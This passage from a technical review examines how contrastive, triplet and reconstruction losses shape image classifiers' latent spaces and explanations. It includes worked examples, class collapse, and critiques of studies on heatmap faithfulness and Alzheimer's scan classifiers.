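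"Contrastive" also describes a kind of explanation. An ordinary heatmap shows why a classifier answered "gull", while a contrastive explanation shows why it answered "gull" and not "tern". The contrastive explanation might therefore ignore the white plumage that both birds share and highlight only the bill. *VOICE* (2024) describes how to adapt gradient methods such as Grad-CAM to answer the question "Why P, rather than Q?" *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) answers it with human-understandable concepts, which it compares across images with similar latent vectors. These methods explain an existing classifier and don't need a contrastive loss. Dhurandhar's 2018 search for small changes to an image is also contrastive in this sense.

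The "contrastivity" score measures how much the heatmap for the predicted class differs from the heatmap for another class on the same image. A contrastive loss doesn't guarantee good contrastivity, and Arrighi and colleagues found that it made contrastivity worse on one of their two datasets.

### Pairs, triplets and batches

The oldest contrastive loss compares two images at a time. Lee (2025), in *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives*, traces it to a 2005 paper by Sumit Chopra and colleagues. If d is the distance between two latent vectors, the pair loss is

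L_pair = ½ [ y d² + (1 − y) max(0, m − d)² ]

Here y is 1 if the images count as similar and 0 if they don't, and m is the margin, a chosen distance. With a margin of 1, two gull images whose vectors are 0.6 apart have a loss of 0.18, which reaches zero only when the vectors coincide. A gull image and a sparrow image at the same distance have a loss of 0.08, which reaches zero once their vectors are 1 apart. Without the margin, training could keep lowering the loss by pushing the classes further apart. Some researchers apply the same formula to heatmaps instead of latent vectors.

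The triplet loss doesn't require images of one class to coincide. It takes an image called the anchor, a positive from the same class and a negative from another class, and compares the two distances:

L_triplet = max(0, d(a, p)² − d(a, n)² + m)

The loss is zero when the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by the margin. Most random triplets soon reach zero loss and contribute nothing to training, so researchers search for triplets with a nonzero loss. Arrighi and colleagues looked for "semi-hard" negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin.

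Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) introduced the supervised contrastive loss in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*. It compares each image with all the others in the batch. They make two randomly altered copies of every image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. The encoder turns each copy into a latent vector of 2,048 numbers, and a small projection network reduces that to 128 numbers. They scale the result to length 1, so that the inner product of two projected vectors measures their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. For an anchor i with projected vector u_i, the loss is

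L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p in P(i)} log [ exp(u_i·u_p / τ) / Σ_{a in A(i)} exp(u_i·u_a / τ) ]

P(i) contains the other copies in the batch that share copy i's label, and A(i) contains all the other copies. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities.

The fraction inside the logarithm is a softmax, as in cross-entropy, but over the other images in the batch instead of the classes. The loss is low when the softmax assigns most of its weight to images of the anchor's class. Khosla and colleagues show that the triplet loss is a special case with one positive and one negative. When they moved the average over the positives inside the logarithm, accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, fell from 78.7% to 67.4%.

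After this stage, they discard the projection network, freeze the encoder and train a linear classification layer on its latent vectors. The loss therefore acts directly on the projection network's 128 outputs, which the finished classifier doesn't use. It clusters the latent vectors only indirectly, so those clusters may be looser than one would expect from the loss.

### A worked example

Suppose an anchor has one positive with a similarity of 0.8, and two negatives with similarities of 0.5 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss is

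−log [ e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁵ + e²) ] = 0.051

At a temperature of 0.5, the exponents shrink to 1.6, 1.0 and 0.4, and the loss rises to 0.615. The similarities are the same, but the softmax divides the total differently:

| Temperature | Positive (0.8) | Nearer negative (0.5) | Further negative (0.2) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 54.1% | 29.7% | 16.3% | 0.615 |

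Each negative pushes on the anchor in proportion to its share. The nearer negative supplies about 95% of the push at a temperature of 0.1, but 65% at 0.5. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the images the encoder is most likely to confuse with the anchor. Khosla and colleagues used 0.1 and found that lower temperatures generally worked better, although extremely low ones made training numerically unstable.

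By contrast, the triplet loss with a margin of 0.3 is already zero for the same images, so they have no further effect on training. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the similarity, which gives 0.4 for the positive and 1.0 for the nearer negative. The difference of 0.6 is larger than the margin.

When an anchor has several positives, the supervised contrastive loss also evens out the similarities within a class, which can make two closely matched images less similar. Suppose the anchor is a gull image with two positives, at similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, and no negatives near enough to matter. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss is 1.55. If the closer positive moves away until both similarities are 0.6, the loss falls to 0.69.

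*Dissecting Supervised Constrastive Learning* proves that, under mild assumptions, cross-entropy and the supervised contrastive loss both reach their minimum when each class collapses to a single point. If training reached that minimum, the two losses would arrange the classes in the same way. Any difference in their explanations must therefore come from how training approaches the minimum or from other differences in the training procedure.

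### How tighter clusters could improve explanations

A nearest-example explanation works badly when classes overlap in the latent space. If a gull's nearest training image is a tern, the displayed example contradicts the prediction. Tighter, better separated classes make such contradictions rarer. Lee's analysis derives a standard contrastive loss as an approximation to a prototype-based loss, which attracts each image to the average vector of its own class and repels it from the most similar average of another class. An encoder trained with the contrastive loss should therefore suit a classifier that labels images by their nearest prototype.

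However, the choice of example within the class may become less informative. A user shown a particular gull will assume it resembles the new photograph more than other gulls do. The supervised contrastive loss discourages such differences in similarity, so the nearest gull may be only slightly nearer than the rest.

Some evidence comes from human ratings, though not of image classifiers. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) trained prototype networks on electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They applied a contrastive loss to the vector of similarities between a recording and the prototypes, treating two recordings as similar if they came from the same patient. They used the labels only in a later stage. People rated the resulting prototypes and explanations above those of a network that had learned its prototypes from labels. This supports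 contrastive training in general, but not the argument about tight classes, because the loss did not pull recordings with the same diagnosis together. The ratings also measure only how plausible the explanations are to people, not how faithful they are to the network.

For heatmaps, the argument depends on how the classifier computes its scores. The networks that Arrighi and colleagues used average the last layer's activations over a spatial grid to get the latent vector z, and then apply a linear layer. If A_ij is the vector of activations at one grid position, a class's score is

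w·z + constant = average over all positions of (w·A_ij) + constant

In such a network, the gradient of the score is the same at every position, so the heatmap is proportional to w·A_ij before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. The heatmap thus shows how much each grid position contributes to the score, but not how much each part of the image contributes, because the activations at one position can contain information from elsewhere in the image, as Wang and Lu's background experiments suggest.

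A contrastive loss changes the activations. If the training photographs show gulls over lakes, beaches and rooftops, an encoder can bring their vectors together by keeping what the pictures share, which is mainly the bird. The positions over the bird should then contribute more of the score, and the heatmap should become more compact. But if nearly all the gulls are over water, as in Waterbirds, the pictures also share the water, and the loss doesn't train the encoder to ignore it.

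### Heatmaps after contrastive training

Arrighi and colleagues tested whether contrastive training improves heatmaps. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, a set of 66,865 photographs in 50 classes with an outline drawn around each object. They trained each network from scratch with cross-entropy, the supervised contrastive loss or the triplet loss, using five random seeds per loss. They then fitted a linear layer, or linear probe, to the frozen contrastive encoders to produce the class scores that Grad-CAM needs.

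They measured five properties of the heatmaps:

- **Faithfulness**, by pixel flipping. They removed pixels in order of importance according to the heatmap, tracked the classifier's output for the predicted class, and computed the area under the curve. If the heatmap identifies the pixels that matter, the output falls quickly and the area is small.
- **Continuity**, by adding slight random noise to the image and measuring the similarity of the heatmaps before and after.
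- **Contrastivity**, by measuring the similarity of the heatmaps for the predicted class and a randomly chosen other class. A lower similarity is better.
- **Complexity**, by the entropy of the heatmap, which is low when the heatmap is concentrated in a small area.
- **Coherence**, by how well the heatmap matches the outline of the object. This is a test of plausibility, and only ImageNet-S50 has the outlines it requires.

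The paper's formula for pixel flipping uses the drop in the output, so a larger area would be better. But the text describes the area under the output itself, and the paper treats lower values as better in its results.

The table gives the average results for Grad-CAM:

| Measure | CIFAR-10: cross-entropy | CIFAR-10: supervised contrastive | CIFAR-10: triplet | ImageNet-S50: cross-entropy | ImageNet-S50: supervised contrastive | ImageNet-S50: triplet |
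|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 95.32% | 94.83% | 94.68% | 89.17% | 85.85% | 82.55% |
| Pixel flipping (lower) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Continuity (higher) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Contrastivity (lower) | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Complexity (lower) | 6.81 | 6.39 | 6.71 | 10.20 | 9.70 | 10.07 |
| Heatmap's peak on the object (higher) | – | – | – | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
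| Share of heatmap on the object (higher) | – | – | – | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The supervised contrastive loss improved pixel flipping scores on both datasets by far more than the variation between runs (about 0.01 at most). It also made the heatmaps more compact. If entropy was calculated with natural logarithms, a uniform patch with the same entropy as the heatmaps would cover about 89% of a CIFAR-10 image for cross-entropy training and 58% for the contrastive loss. On ImageNet-S50, it would cover about 54% and 33%.

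The contrastive loss lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive classifier made about 49 more mistakes per 10,000 images. On ImageNet-S50, its error rate rose by nearly a third, from 10.8% to 14.2%. However, Khosla and colleagues found that the contrastive loss raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.0% to 96.0%, so the loss does not always lower accuracy.

Contrastivity got worse, although Arrighi and colleagues had expected it to improve along with faithfulness and continuity. The change on CIFAR-10 is within the variation between runs, but the one on ImageNet-S50 is clear. A possible reason is that they measured both continuity and contrastivity with SSIM, a similarity measure that treats two blank regions as a perfect match. Compact heatmaps have more blank area in common, so they can score as more similar in both tests, which would improve continuity and worsen contrastivity.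 If so, part of the gain in continuity is a side effect of compactness.

The triplet loss gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, it beat cross-entropy on every measure except accuracy. On ImageNet-S50, it did slightly worse than cross-entropy on pixel flipping, and its heatmaps were scattered and fell on the object less often. Pulling images of the same class together is therefore not enough to produce better heatmaps.

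Arrighi and colleagues call the coherence results too noisy to support a conclusion, yet their closing paragraph lists coherence among the main gains. The reported noise is also misleading, because the ± values apparently describe variation between images, not uncertainty about the average. For the heatmap's peak, they report 0.84 ± 0.37 for cross-entropy and 0.85 ± 0.36 for the contrastive loss. A yes-or-no result that is "yes" for 84% of images always has a standard deviation of 0.37.

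On a test set of 1,000 images, the average would be uncertain by about 0.01. Given that uncertainty, the triplet loss's drop to 0.67 is probably real, but the difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is too small to be meaningful. The share of the heatmap on the object rose from 0.63 to 0.68 with Grad-CAM but fell from 0.71 to 0.68 with Eigen-CAM, another heatmap method. The evidence on coherence is inconclusive because the two methods give opposite results.

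### Other possible causes of the gain in faithfulness

The classifiers differed in how their training images were altered, as well as in their loss. On CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy networks trained on images with small shifts and mirror flips. The supervised contrastive networks also trained on images with random colour changes, conversions to grey, and crops that could keep as little as 20% of the image. On ImageNet-S50, both kinds of network trained on strongly cropped images, but only the contrastive networks trained with colour changes, conversions to grey and blurring.

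This kind of augmentation can affect heatmaps even when the loss stays the same. *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability* (2023) found that changing only the augmentation shifts the scores of saliency maps. It also warns that pixel-deletion scores give biased comparisons between models, because some models are less affected by missing pixels than others.

On CIFAR-10, the contrastive encoders also trained for longer, with 500 epochs (passes through the training data) compared with 200 for the cross-entropy networks, and batch sizes and learning rates differed. The ImageNet-S50 comparison is fairer in training length, with 160 epochs for each, but it has the larger gap in accuracy.

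Training length can strongly affect a comparison between these losses. Salama (2020), a programming tutorial also titled *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained encoders on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs and got 64.2% accuracy with cross-entropy and 73.0% with the contrastive loss. That lead of about nine points was only one point in Khosla and colleagues' full-length training. Khosla and colleagues also trained cross-entropy for longer on ImageNet to see whether it would catch up, but its accuracy fell to 77.0% at 1,400 epochs. Arrighi and colleagues report no similar check of training length for their heatmaps.

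The difference in accuracy could also affect the pixel-flipping score, as Arrighi and colleagues acknowledge. A less confident classifier starts with a lower output, which leaves less area under the curve. If two classifiers started at 0.95 and 0.80, and removing pixels reduced both probabilities by the same proportion, the second would score 16% lower, although its heatmaps would be no better. Confidence probably doesn't explain the whole change, since the scores fell by 27% on CIFAR-10 and 41% on ImageNet-S50.

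Arrighi and colleagues raise the more basic problem that removing pixels produces images unlike any in the training data, and a cross-entropy classifier may respond to them erratically. Earlier research suggests that contrastive classifiers are better at detecting unfamiliar images, so their outputs may be more reliable during pixel flipping. If so, the cross-entropy heatmaps may be just as faithful as the contrastive ones, but the test measures their faithfulness less accurately.

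The bias could also go in the opposite direction. A network that has learned to recognise birds from small crops may keep predicting "gull" after most of the bird has been removed. Its output would fall slowly, so its heatmap would get a worse score than it should. Without matched training, one can't tell which effect is larger.

Eigen-CAM shows the main pattern in the last layer's activations without using the class scores or their gradients. Its pixel-flipping score still improved from 0.36 to 0.26 on CIFAR-10, the same gain as Grad-CAM's, and from 0.18 to 0.13 on ImageNet-S50. Because the two methods are so different, their shared improvement probably comes from a change in the network. The activations may have become better organised, which would be a real benefit, or the output may just fall faster no matter which pixels are removed.

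A random baseline could separate these possibilities. For each network, one would also remove pixels in random order and compare the two curves. If the contrastive network's output falls just as fast with random removal, its heatmaps don't explain the low score. Gautam and colleagues included such a baseline when they tested ProtoVAE. One would also need to train a cross-entropy network with the same augmentation and for the same number of epochs. Arrighi and colleagues mention another option, F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes the classifier before measuring faithfulness so that altered images are more familiar to it.

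Until someone runs these comparisons, the result supports only the claim that this contrastive training procedure produces more compact heatmaps that score better on pixel flipping. It is not yet clear how much of the improvement comes from the loss, or whether the heatmaps describe the classifier's decisions more accurately.

### Latent Boost and the meaning of "interpretable"

Geißler, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Interpretability Through Loss-Defined Classification Objective in Structured Latent Spaces*, report that a distance-based loss improves both interpretability and accuracy. Their method, Latent Boost, keeps cross-entropy and adds the new loss throughout most of the training:

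L = λ L_distance + (1 − λ) L_class

At λ = 0.75, the distance loss has three times the weight of the classification loss, which corresponds to b = 3 in the composite objective.

They first tried four existing losses, including the pair and triplet losses. The magnet loss, which compares an image's distance from the centre of its own cluster with its distances from the centres of other clusters, worked best. Latent Boost modifies this loss. It first compresses the latent vectors, keeping the directions that account for 95% of their variation, which reduces 512 dimensions to between 40 and 65 on CIFAR-10. It also measures the spread of each cluster separately, and during training it shifts the emphasis from tightening clusters to separating them.

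Accuracy, averaged over five runs, rose on all three datasets, from 88.59% to 90.86% on Fashion-MNIST, from 85.88% to 88.44% on CIFAR-10, and from 61.77% to 63.04% on CIFAR-100. Training also needed 13% to 21% fewer epochs.

The evidence for interpretability is much weaker. Geißler and colleagues define a classification as interpretable if it is correct and the clusters of the classes are as separate and distinct as possible. They measure this with the silhouette score, which compares an image's average distance a from its own class with its average distance b from the nearest other class:

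silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An image with a = 2 and b = 3 scores 0.33. The average score rose from 0.347 to 0.395 on Fashion-MNIST, from 0.131 to 0.351 on CIFAR-10, and from −0.280 to −0.250 on CIFAR-100. In two-dimensional plots of the latent space, the clusters also look denser on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

These measurements show that a loss designed to separate clusters did separate them, but not that anyone can understand the classifier better. Geißler and colleagues did not test heatmaps, nearest examples or prototypes, or ask people to use the latent space to explain or predict an answer. The silhouette score can even improve when information is lost, because complete class collapse, where all images in a class map to the same point, would give a perfect 1.

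The score is also a poor guide to the classifier's accuracy. A negative average means that images tend to lie closer to some other class than to their own. Yet the CIFAR-100 network labelled 63% of images correctly, because a classification layer can use a few informative directions that contribute little to the overall distance.

The accuracy results also need some caution, because Geißler and colleagues tried 11 values of the weight λ between 0.1 and 0.9 and reported the test accuracy of the best one for each dataset. Researchers usually choose the weight on separate validation images, since picking the best of several test results favours lucky runs. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the gain of 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, where results at the same weight typically varied by about 0.3 points. But accuracy depended heavily on the weight, and at λ = 0.3 and below, Latent Boost did worse than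 the baseline on CIFAR-10, falling to 83.11% at λ = 0.1.

Some of the reported figures also can't be right. The paper lists both accuracy and the micro-averaged F1 score, which are equal when every image has exactly one label and one prediction. For CIFAR-10 at λ = 0.7, however, it reports an accuracy of 88.15% and an F1 of 0.8641, a difference of 1.7 points. At λ = 0.75 the two agree, so the best CIFAR-10 result is at least consistent.

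Geißler and colleagues' baselines left plenty of room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, their VGG-16 reached 85.88% accuracy, while Arrighi and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 reached 95.32%. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy alone reached 61.77% in Geißler and colleagues' experiments and 75.3% in Khosla and colleagues'. Latent Boost reached 63.04%, still about 12 points below Khosla and colleagues' cross-entropy result, so the added loss may only have compensated for weak training.

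## Training with both losses at once

In principle, a classifier trained with both losses could combine their advantages. The contrastive loss would make the labels of its nearest examples match its predictions, and the reconstruction loss would keep enough detail for a decoder to reconstruct the image. But the two losses conflict on images of the same class, because the contrastive loss pulls their representations together while the reconstruction loss preserves the differences between them.

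### Two handwritten 7s

Suppose the training set contains an upright 7 and a slanted 7. Because both have the same label, the supervised contrastive loss is lowest when their latent vectors are identical. But the decoder produces the same image from identical vectors, while with different vectors the reconstruction error could be zero. If 60 pixels are white in one original and black in the other, the best single reconstruction is grey at those pixels. Its squared error is 60 × 0.25 = 15 per image, more than three times the average of 4.22 in Li and colleagues' digit network.

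Once the classes are well separated, merging the two vectors hardly lowers the contrastive loss. For example, if the temperature is 0.1 and the only negative is a handwritten 1 with a similarity of 0.2 to the upright 7, raising the similarity between the 7s from 0.9 to 1 lowers the loss from 0.0009 to 0.0003. The grey pixels add 0.75 at the weight of 0.05 that Li and colleagues gave their reconstruction loss, so the sum of the two losses is lower when the vectors stay separate.

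Early in training, if the 1 has a similarity of 0.85 to the upright 7, the contrastive loss pulls the 7s together about 400 times as strongly. The encoder may then lose the slant before the decoder has learned to use it.

Vectors can nearly collapse and still give good reconstructions, because a decoder can turn a small difference between vectors into a large difference between pictures. The two 7s could decode correctly even if their vectors were almost indistinguishable by distance, which nearest-example explanations rely on.

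### Class collapse and neural collapse

Class collapse also happens without a contrastive loss. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports it in ordinary classifiers whose training continued after they had labelled every training image correctly. The paper uses the term "neural collapse" for class collapse together with three related patterns.

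*Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) proved that when the supervised contrastive loss is at its minimum, each class collapses to a single point and these points form a regular simplex, with all the points equally far apart. With ten classes, any two points have a similarity of −1/9. The proof assumes classes of equal size, enough latent dimensions and an encoder that can place each image anywhere. Cross-entropy has the same optimal arrangement when the length of the latent vectors is limited, but contrastive training tended to get closer to it in the paper's experiments.

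These results concern the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18's collapse on the CIFAR-10 training images did not extend to the test images, and that in several settings more collapse in training was associated with worse test results. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that some minima of a supervised contrastive loss preserve differences between subclasses in new images, but that the minimum with the smallest weights does not. In its experiments, gradient descent reached minima that collapse the subclasses.

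### Keeping the differences within a class

In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) tried an autoencoder and a within-class contrastive term as remedies. The contrastive term pulls an image towards an altered copy of itself and pushes it away from other images of its class.

Chen and colleagues point out that spreading out a class does not ensure that similar images end up close together. If the encoder is flexible enough, the latent vectors for images of the digit 7 can be shuffled among those images without changing the loss, so a slanted 7 might land next to an upright one and far from other slanted ones. Data augmentation helps because it ties each vector to the content of its image. When they removed augmentation from the within-class term, accuracy on their CIFAR-10 test fell from 77.1% to 41.7%.

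That test measures how much detail survives within a class. They trained encoders on broad labels, such as "animal" and "vehicle" for CIFAR-10, then froze them and fitted a linear layer to predict the narrow labels. All the encoders in this table also had a cross-entropy loss:

| Losses added to cross-entropy | CIFAR-10 (2 broad, 10 narrow classes) | CIFAR-100 (20 broad, 100 narrow) | TinyImageNet (67 broad, 200 narrow) |
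|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 54.2% | 44.4% |
| Reconstruction | 71.4% | 62.9% | 47.1% |
| Supervised contrastive | 51.8% | 56.1% | 43.9% |
| Supervised contrastive and reconstruction | 71.7% | 63.8% | 49.3% |
| Supervised contrastive and within-class | 77.1% | 58.7% | 45.8% |
| All three | 79.1% | 65.0% | 49.6% |

The supervised contrastive loss erased much of the detail on CIFAR-10, where there were only two broad classes, but not on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues explain that fewer classes make collapse easier.

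Chen and colleagues trained the autoencoder separately and joined its latent vector to the contrastive one, so the two losses never shared an encoder. The contrastive vector stayed as collapsed as before, but the linear layer could get the missing detail from the autoencoder's vector, which would explain why adding reconstruction seems to undo the damage. On CIFAR-10, the combined vector did only 0.3 points better than the autoencoder's vector alone.

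The CIFAR-10 results also overstate the benefit of reconstruction, because the autoencoder was trained with a cross-entropy loss too, and cross-entropy alone reached 71.1% accuracy. A generic autoencoder reached 41.4%, and joining its vector to the contrastive one raised accuracy only from 51.8% to 55.4%. On CIFAR-100, however, adding reconstruction to cross-entropy raised accuracy by 8.7 points, so reconstruction did preserve useful detail there.

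Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, object to the within-class term. On its own, it can be lowest when images of the same class are further apart than images of different classes. They recommend the ordinary self-supervised contrastive loss instead, which pulls an image towards its altered copies and pushes it away from all other images, whatever their class. They give this loss a weight α and the supervised loss a weight 1 − α. For m classes with many images each, they proved that the minimum avoids collapse exactly when

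α > m / (m − 1 + e^(c/τ)), where c = m/(m − 1)

With ten classes, α must exceed 0.549 at a temperature of 0.5. At the commonly used temperature of 0.1, with 200 images of each class in a batch, an α of about 0.005 is enough. This agrees with the example of the 7s, where the final pull towards collapse was so weak that almost any opposing term would outweigh it.

Lee and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and tested its latent vectors on 11 other datasets. Average accuracy was 69.1% with α = 0.5, 68.0% with α = 0, where the vectors nearly collapsed, and 63.1% with α = 1, where training ignored the labels. Near-collapse probably lowered accuracy by only about one point because of where it occurred. They measured it in the output of a projection network, which they removed before the tests, and the encoder's own vectors may have kept more detail.

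*Enriching Knowledge Distillation with Intra-Class Contrastive Learning* (2025) adds a learnable margin to a within-class contrastive loss to keep images from spreading into other classes. It proves that the spread within a class increases with the loss's weight.

### An Alzheimer's classifier that shows similar scans

*Interpretable Alzheimer's Disease Classification Via a Contrastive Diffusion Autoencoder* (Ijishakin, Abdulaal and colleagues, 2023) combines the two kinds of loss specifically to get explanations. Its model labels a brain scan by comparing it with training scans and shows the user the most similar ones.

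They collected 6,137 magnetic resonance scans from public datasets, 1,105 of people with Alzheimer's disease and 5,032 of healthy people. They took one horizontal slice through the middle of the brain from each scan and reduced it to 64 by 64 pixels. An encoder turns each slice into a latent vector, and the model predicts the majority label among the seven training scans with the most similar vectors.

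The decoder is a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. Its reconstruction loss is the squared error in predicting the noise, given the latent vector. The contrastive loss separates the two classes, and a third loss penalises wrong majority votes. The stated objective is the equally weighted sum of the three losses.

Ijishakin and colleagues trained for 340 epochs on reconstruction, until the pictures looked good, and then for another 500 on the contrastive and prediction losses. Their description suggests that they switched reconstruction off for the second stage. If so, nothing in that stage kept the encoder from discarding the detail it had learned. Good reconstructions afterwards would not show that the encoder had kept this detail, because the decoder also receives a noise code computed from the original image, which can supply detail that the latent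 vector lacks.

As written in the paper, the contrastive loss pulls together examples from only one of the two classes. The majority vote also changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow unless the training code uses a smoother version, which the paper does not describe.

The model labelled 88% of 604 test scans correctly. Labelling every scan "healthy" would have been 66% accurate, since 400 of them were healthy. Ijishakin and colleagues call their accuracy comparable to that of six black-box models from other papers, which scored 97%, 91%, 90%, 88%, 84% and 81%. Those papers did not use the same test set, so the comparison can't show whether interpretability reduced accuracy. A comparison with a black-box classifier trained on the same slices would have been more informative.

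Age could also account for part of the 88%. The people in the dataset were aged 18 to 96, with an average age of 45, while Alzheimer's mostly affects old people. Brains shrink both with age and with Alzheimer's, so a model could separate many of the scans by age alone. Ijishakin and colleagues attribute some of the overlap between their two clusters to this similarity between ageing and the disease, but they report no test on patients and healthy people of the same age.

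For each prediction, the model displays the three nearest training scans and a map of the differences between the test scan and the nearest one. Ijishakin and colleagues present examples and judge them intuitive because the scans look alike. They did not ask radiologists to use the explanations, and they did not measure whether the displayed scans were more similar to the test scan than random scans with the same label. That comparison matters because middle slices of healthy brains all look broadly alike.

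The explanation is faithful in one respect, since the scans it displays do count in the vote that decides the label, but it omits four of the seven scans used in that vote. As with prototypes, a doctor might also think the scans were matched on a similar pattern of shrinkage when the encoder had matched them on the patients' ages. Ijishakin and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations do not single out regions of the brain, and call the work a preliminary demonstration.

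### A classifier for brain PET scans

In *A Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning Approach to Alzheimer's Disease Diagnostics using Convolutional Autoencoders*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2022) attached a classifier and a contrastive loss to an autoencoder. They used 1,232 positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which show deposits of the protein beta-amyloid. They weighted the classification, contrastive and reconstruction losses at 1, 0.5 and 0.75.

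Sixteen network designs were trained with and without the contrastive loss. Average accuracy was 80.3% without it and 80.7% with a version based on cosine similarity. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores rank patients above healthy people, fell from 0.848 to 0.843. Neither change is large enough to suggest a real effect.

Accuracy is also a poor measure here because 1,025 of the scans were normal, and always answering "normal" would score 83%. The models detected about 79% of the patients, but more than half of the people they flagged were healthy.

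Jung and colleagues credit the autoencoder with improving performance too, but they report no comparison with and without reconstruction. They added the reconstruction loss only after finding a good model without it, and it is unclear from the paper whether the loss was active in the 16-design comparison. They present plots of the latent space and a Grad-CAM heatmap as evidence of interpretability. The heatmap highlights areas near the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, which is medically plausible, but they did not test whether it faithfully reflects the model's reasoning.

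### Ways to reduce the conflict

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation*, added a class-based contrastive loss to a diffusion reconstruction loss and used both to train CLIP's image encoder, which had originally learned to match photographs with captions. The gradients of the two losses pointed in broadly opposite directions in 86.3% of training steps. The contrastive loss dominated, and the reconstruction loss stopped improving.

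At the best compromise between two losses, their weighted gradients cancel, so they point in exactly opposite directions. The opposing gradients alone therefore don't show that the combination failed. The stalled reconstruction loss is better evidence of a problem, but the stall may depend on the loss weights, so it doesn't support Han and colleagues' broader conclusion that a weighted sum can't reconcile the two aims.

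Their solution is a single contrastive loss on the decoder's output. The output for an image should match both the true noise and the output for an altered copy of the image, and should differ from the outputs for all other images in the batch. This loss no longer uses class labels, so two different 7s would count as a negative pair. That removes part of the conflict, because they no longer have to coincide.

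A milder solution is to give each loss its own output network, or head. *Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (2022) does this with a decoder for the pixels and a separate head for the contrastive loss. The contrastive head can then discard the slant and map the two 7s to the same output while their latent vectors remain different. But the contrastive loss then arranges the latent vectors only indirectly, as with Khosla and colleagues' projection network.

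One can also split the latent vector into a class part and a style part. The contrastive loss and the classifier use only the class part, while the decoder uses both. The two 7s would have the same class part but different style parts. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes a theoretical basis for this split. With very many negatives, contrastive learning recovers the "content" that similar images share, provided the number of content variables is known.

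Splitting the representation into a class part and a style part could make decoded pictures easier to interpret. A decoder could keep an image's style and replace its class part, turning a slanted 7 into a slanted 1. The classifier never receives the style part, so a user would also know that this part can't affect the prediction. This works only if the parts stay separate, because the classifier can use the slant if the class part also encodes it.

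A robotics paper, *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026), tested this kind of split with an added loss that discourages overlap between the two parts. The robot succeeded in 50.3% of simulated tasks with the full method and in 49.0% without that loss.

Loss weights are the simplest control, but their best values depend on the rest of the training. In *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the contrastive weight at 0.005 and changed only how much of each image they hid from the encoder. A linear layer on the encoder's vectors reached only 4.6% accuracy on ImageNet when they hid most of the image from the start, but 72.5% when they hid little at first and gradually more. Their contrastive loss matches images with captions, which can preserve differences within a class,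 so the conflict between the losses came mainly from hiding parts of the images rather than from collapse of those differences.

### Studies that vary one loss at a time

To find out what each loss contributes, one would compare four otherwise identical classifiers: one trained with neither loss, two trained with one loss each, and one trained with both. Chen and colleagues' table comes closest to this comparison, although they used the two losses to train separate encoders. More recent studies usually remove just one loss, and few of them concern image classifiers. For example, *SENSE* (2025) compares autoencoders for simulation data with and without a contrastive loss.

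| Study | Loss added | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Li and colleagues | Reconstruction | Accuracy on ImageNet | 70.8% | 72.5% |
| *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* | Reconstruction | Success in robot tasks | 47.9% | 50.3% |
| *SENSE*, 256 latent numbers | Contrastive | Clustering score | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The first result overstates the benefit of reconstruction. The encoder trained without that loss still had to learn from heavily masked images, which suit reconstruction but harm contrastive learning. An ordinary contrastive model, which is a fairer comparison, reached 71.6%, so training with both losses gained 0.9 points.

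*Contrastive Mutual Information Learning* (2025) found no benefit from adding its contrastive term to a plain or variational autoencoder. The term helped only when combined with another training method. *Contrastive Heliophysical Image Pretraining for Solar Dynamics Observatory Records* (2025) planned a fuller comparison of reconstruction alone, contrastive losses alone and several combinations on images of the sun. As of November 2025, its discussion of the results was still placeholder text.

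None of these comparisons evaluated explanations. Accuracy on narrow labels shows what information a latent vector contains, but not whether the classifier uses it. There is therefore little direct evidence on whether training an image classifier with both losses gives more faithful explanations than training it with one.

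## Losses applied to the explanation itself

The losses described so far shape the latent space, and they change heatmaps only as a side effect. Another approach trains the heatmap directly, by computing it at each training step, comparing it with a target, and adding the mismatch to the loss with a weight λ:

L = L_class + λ L_map

Grad-CAM already uses gradients of the class score, so training generally has to differentiate those gradients again, which takes extra memory and time.

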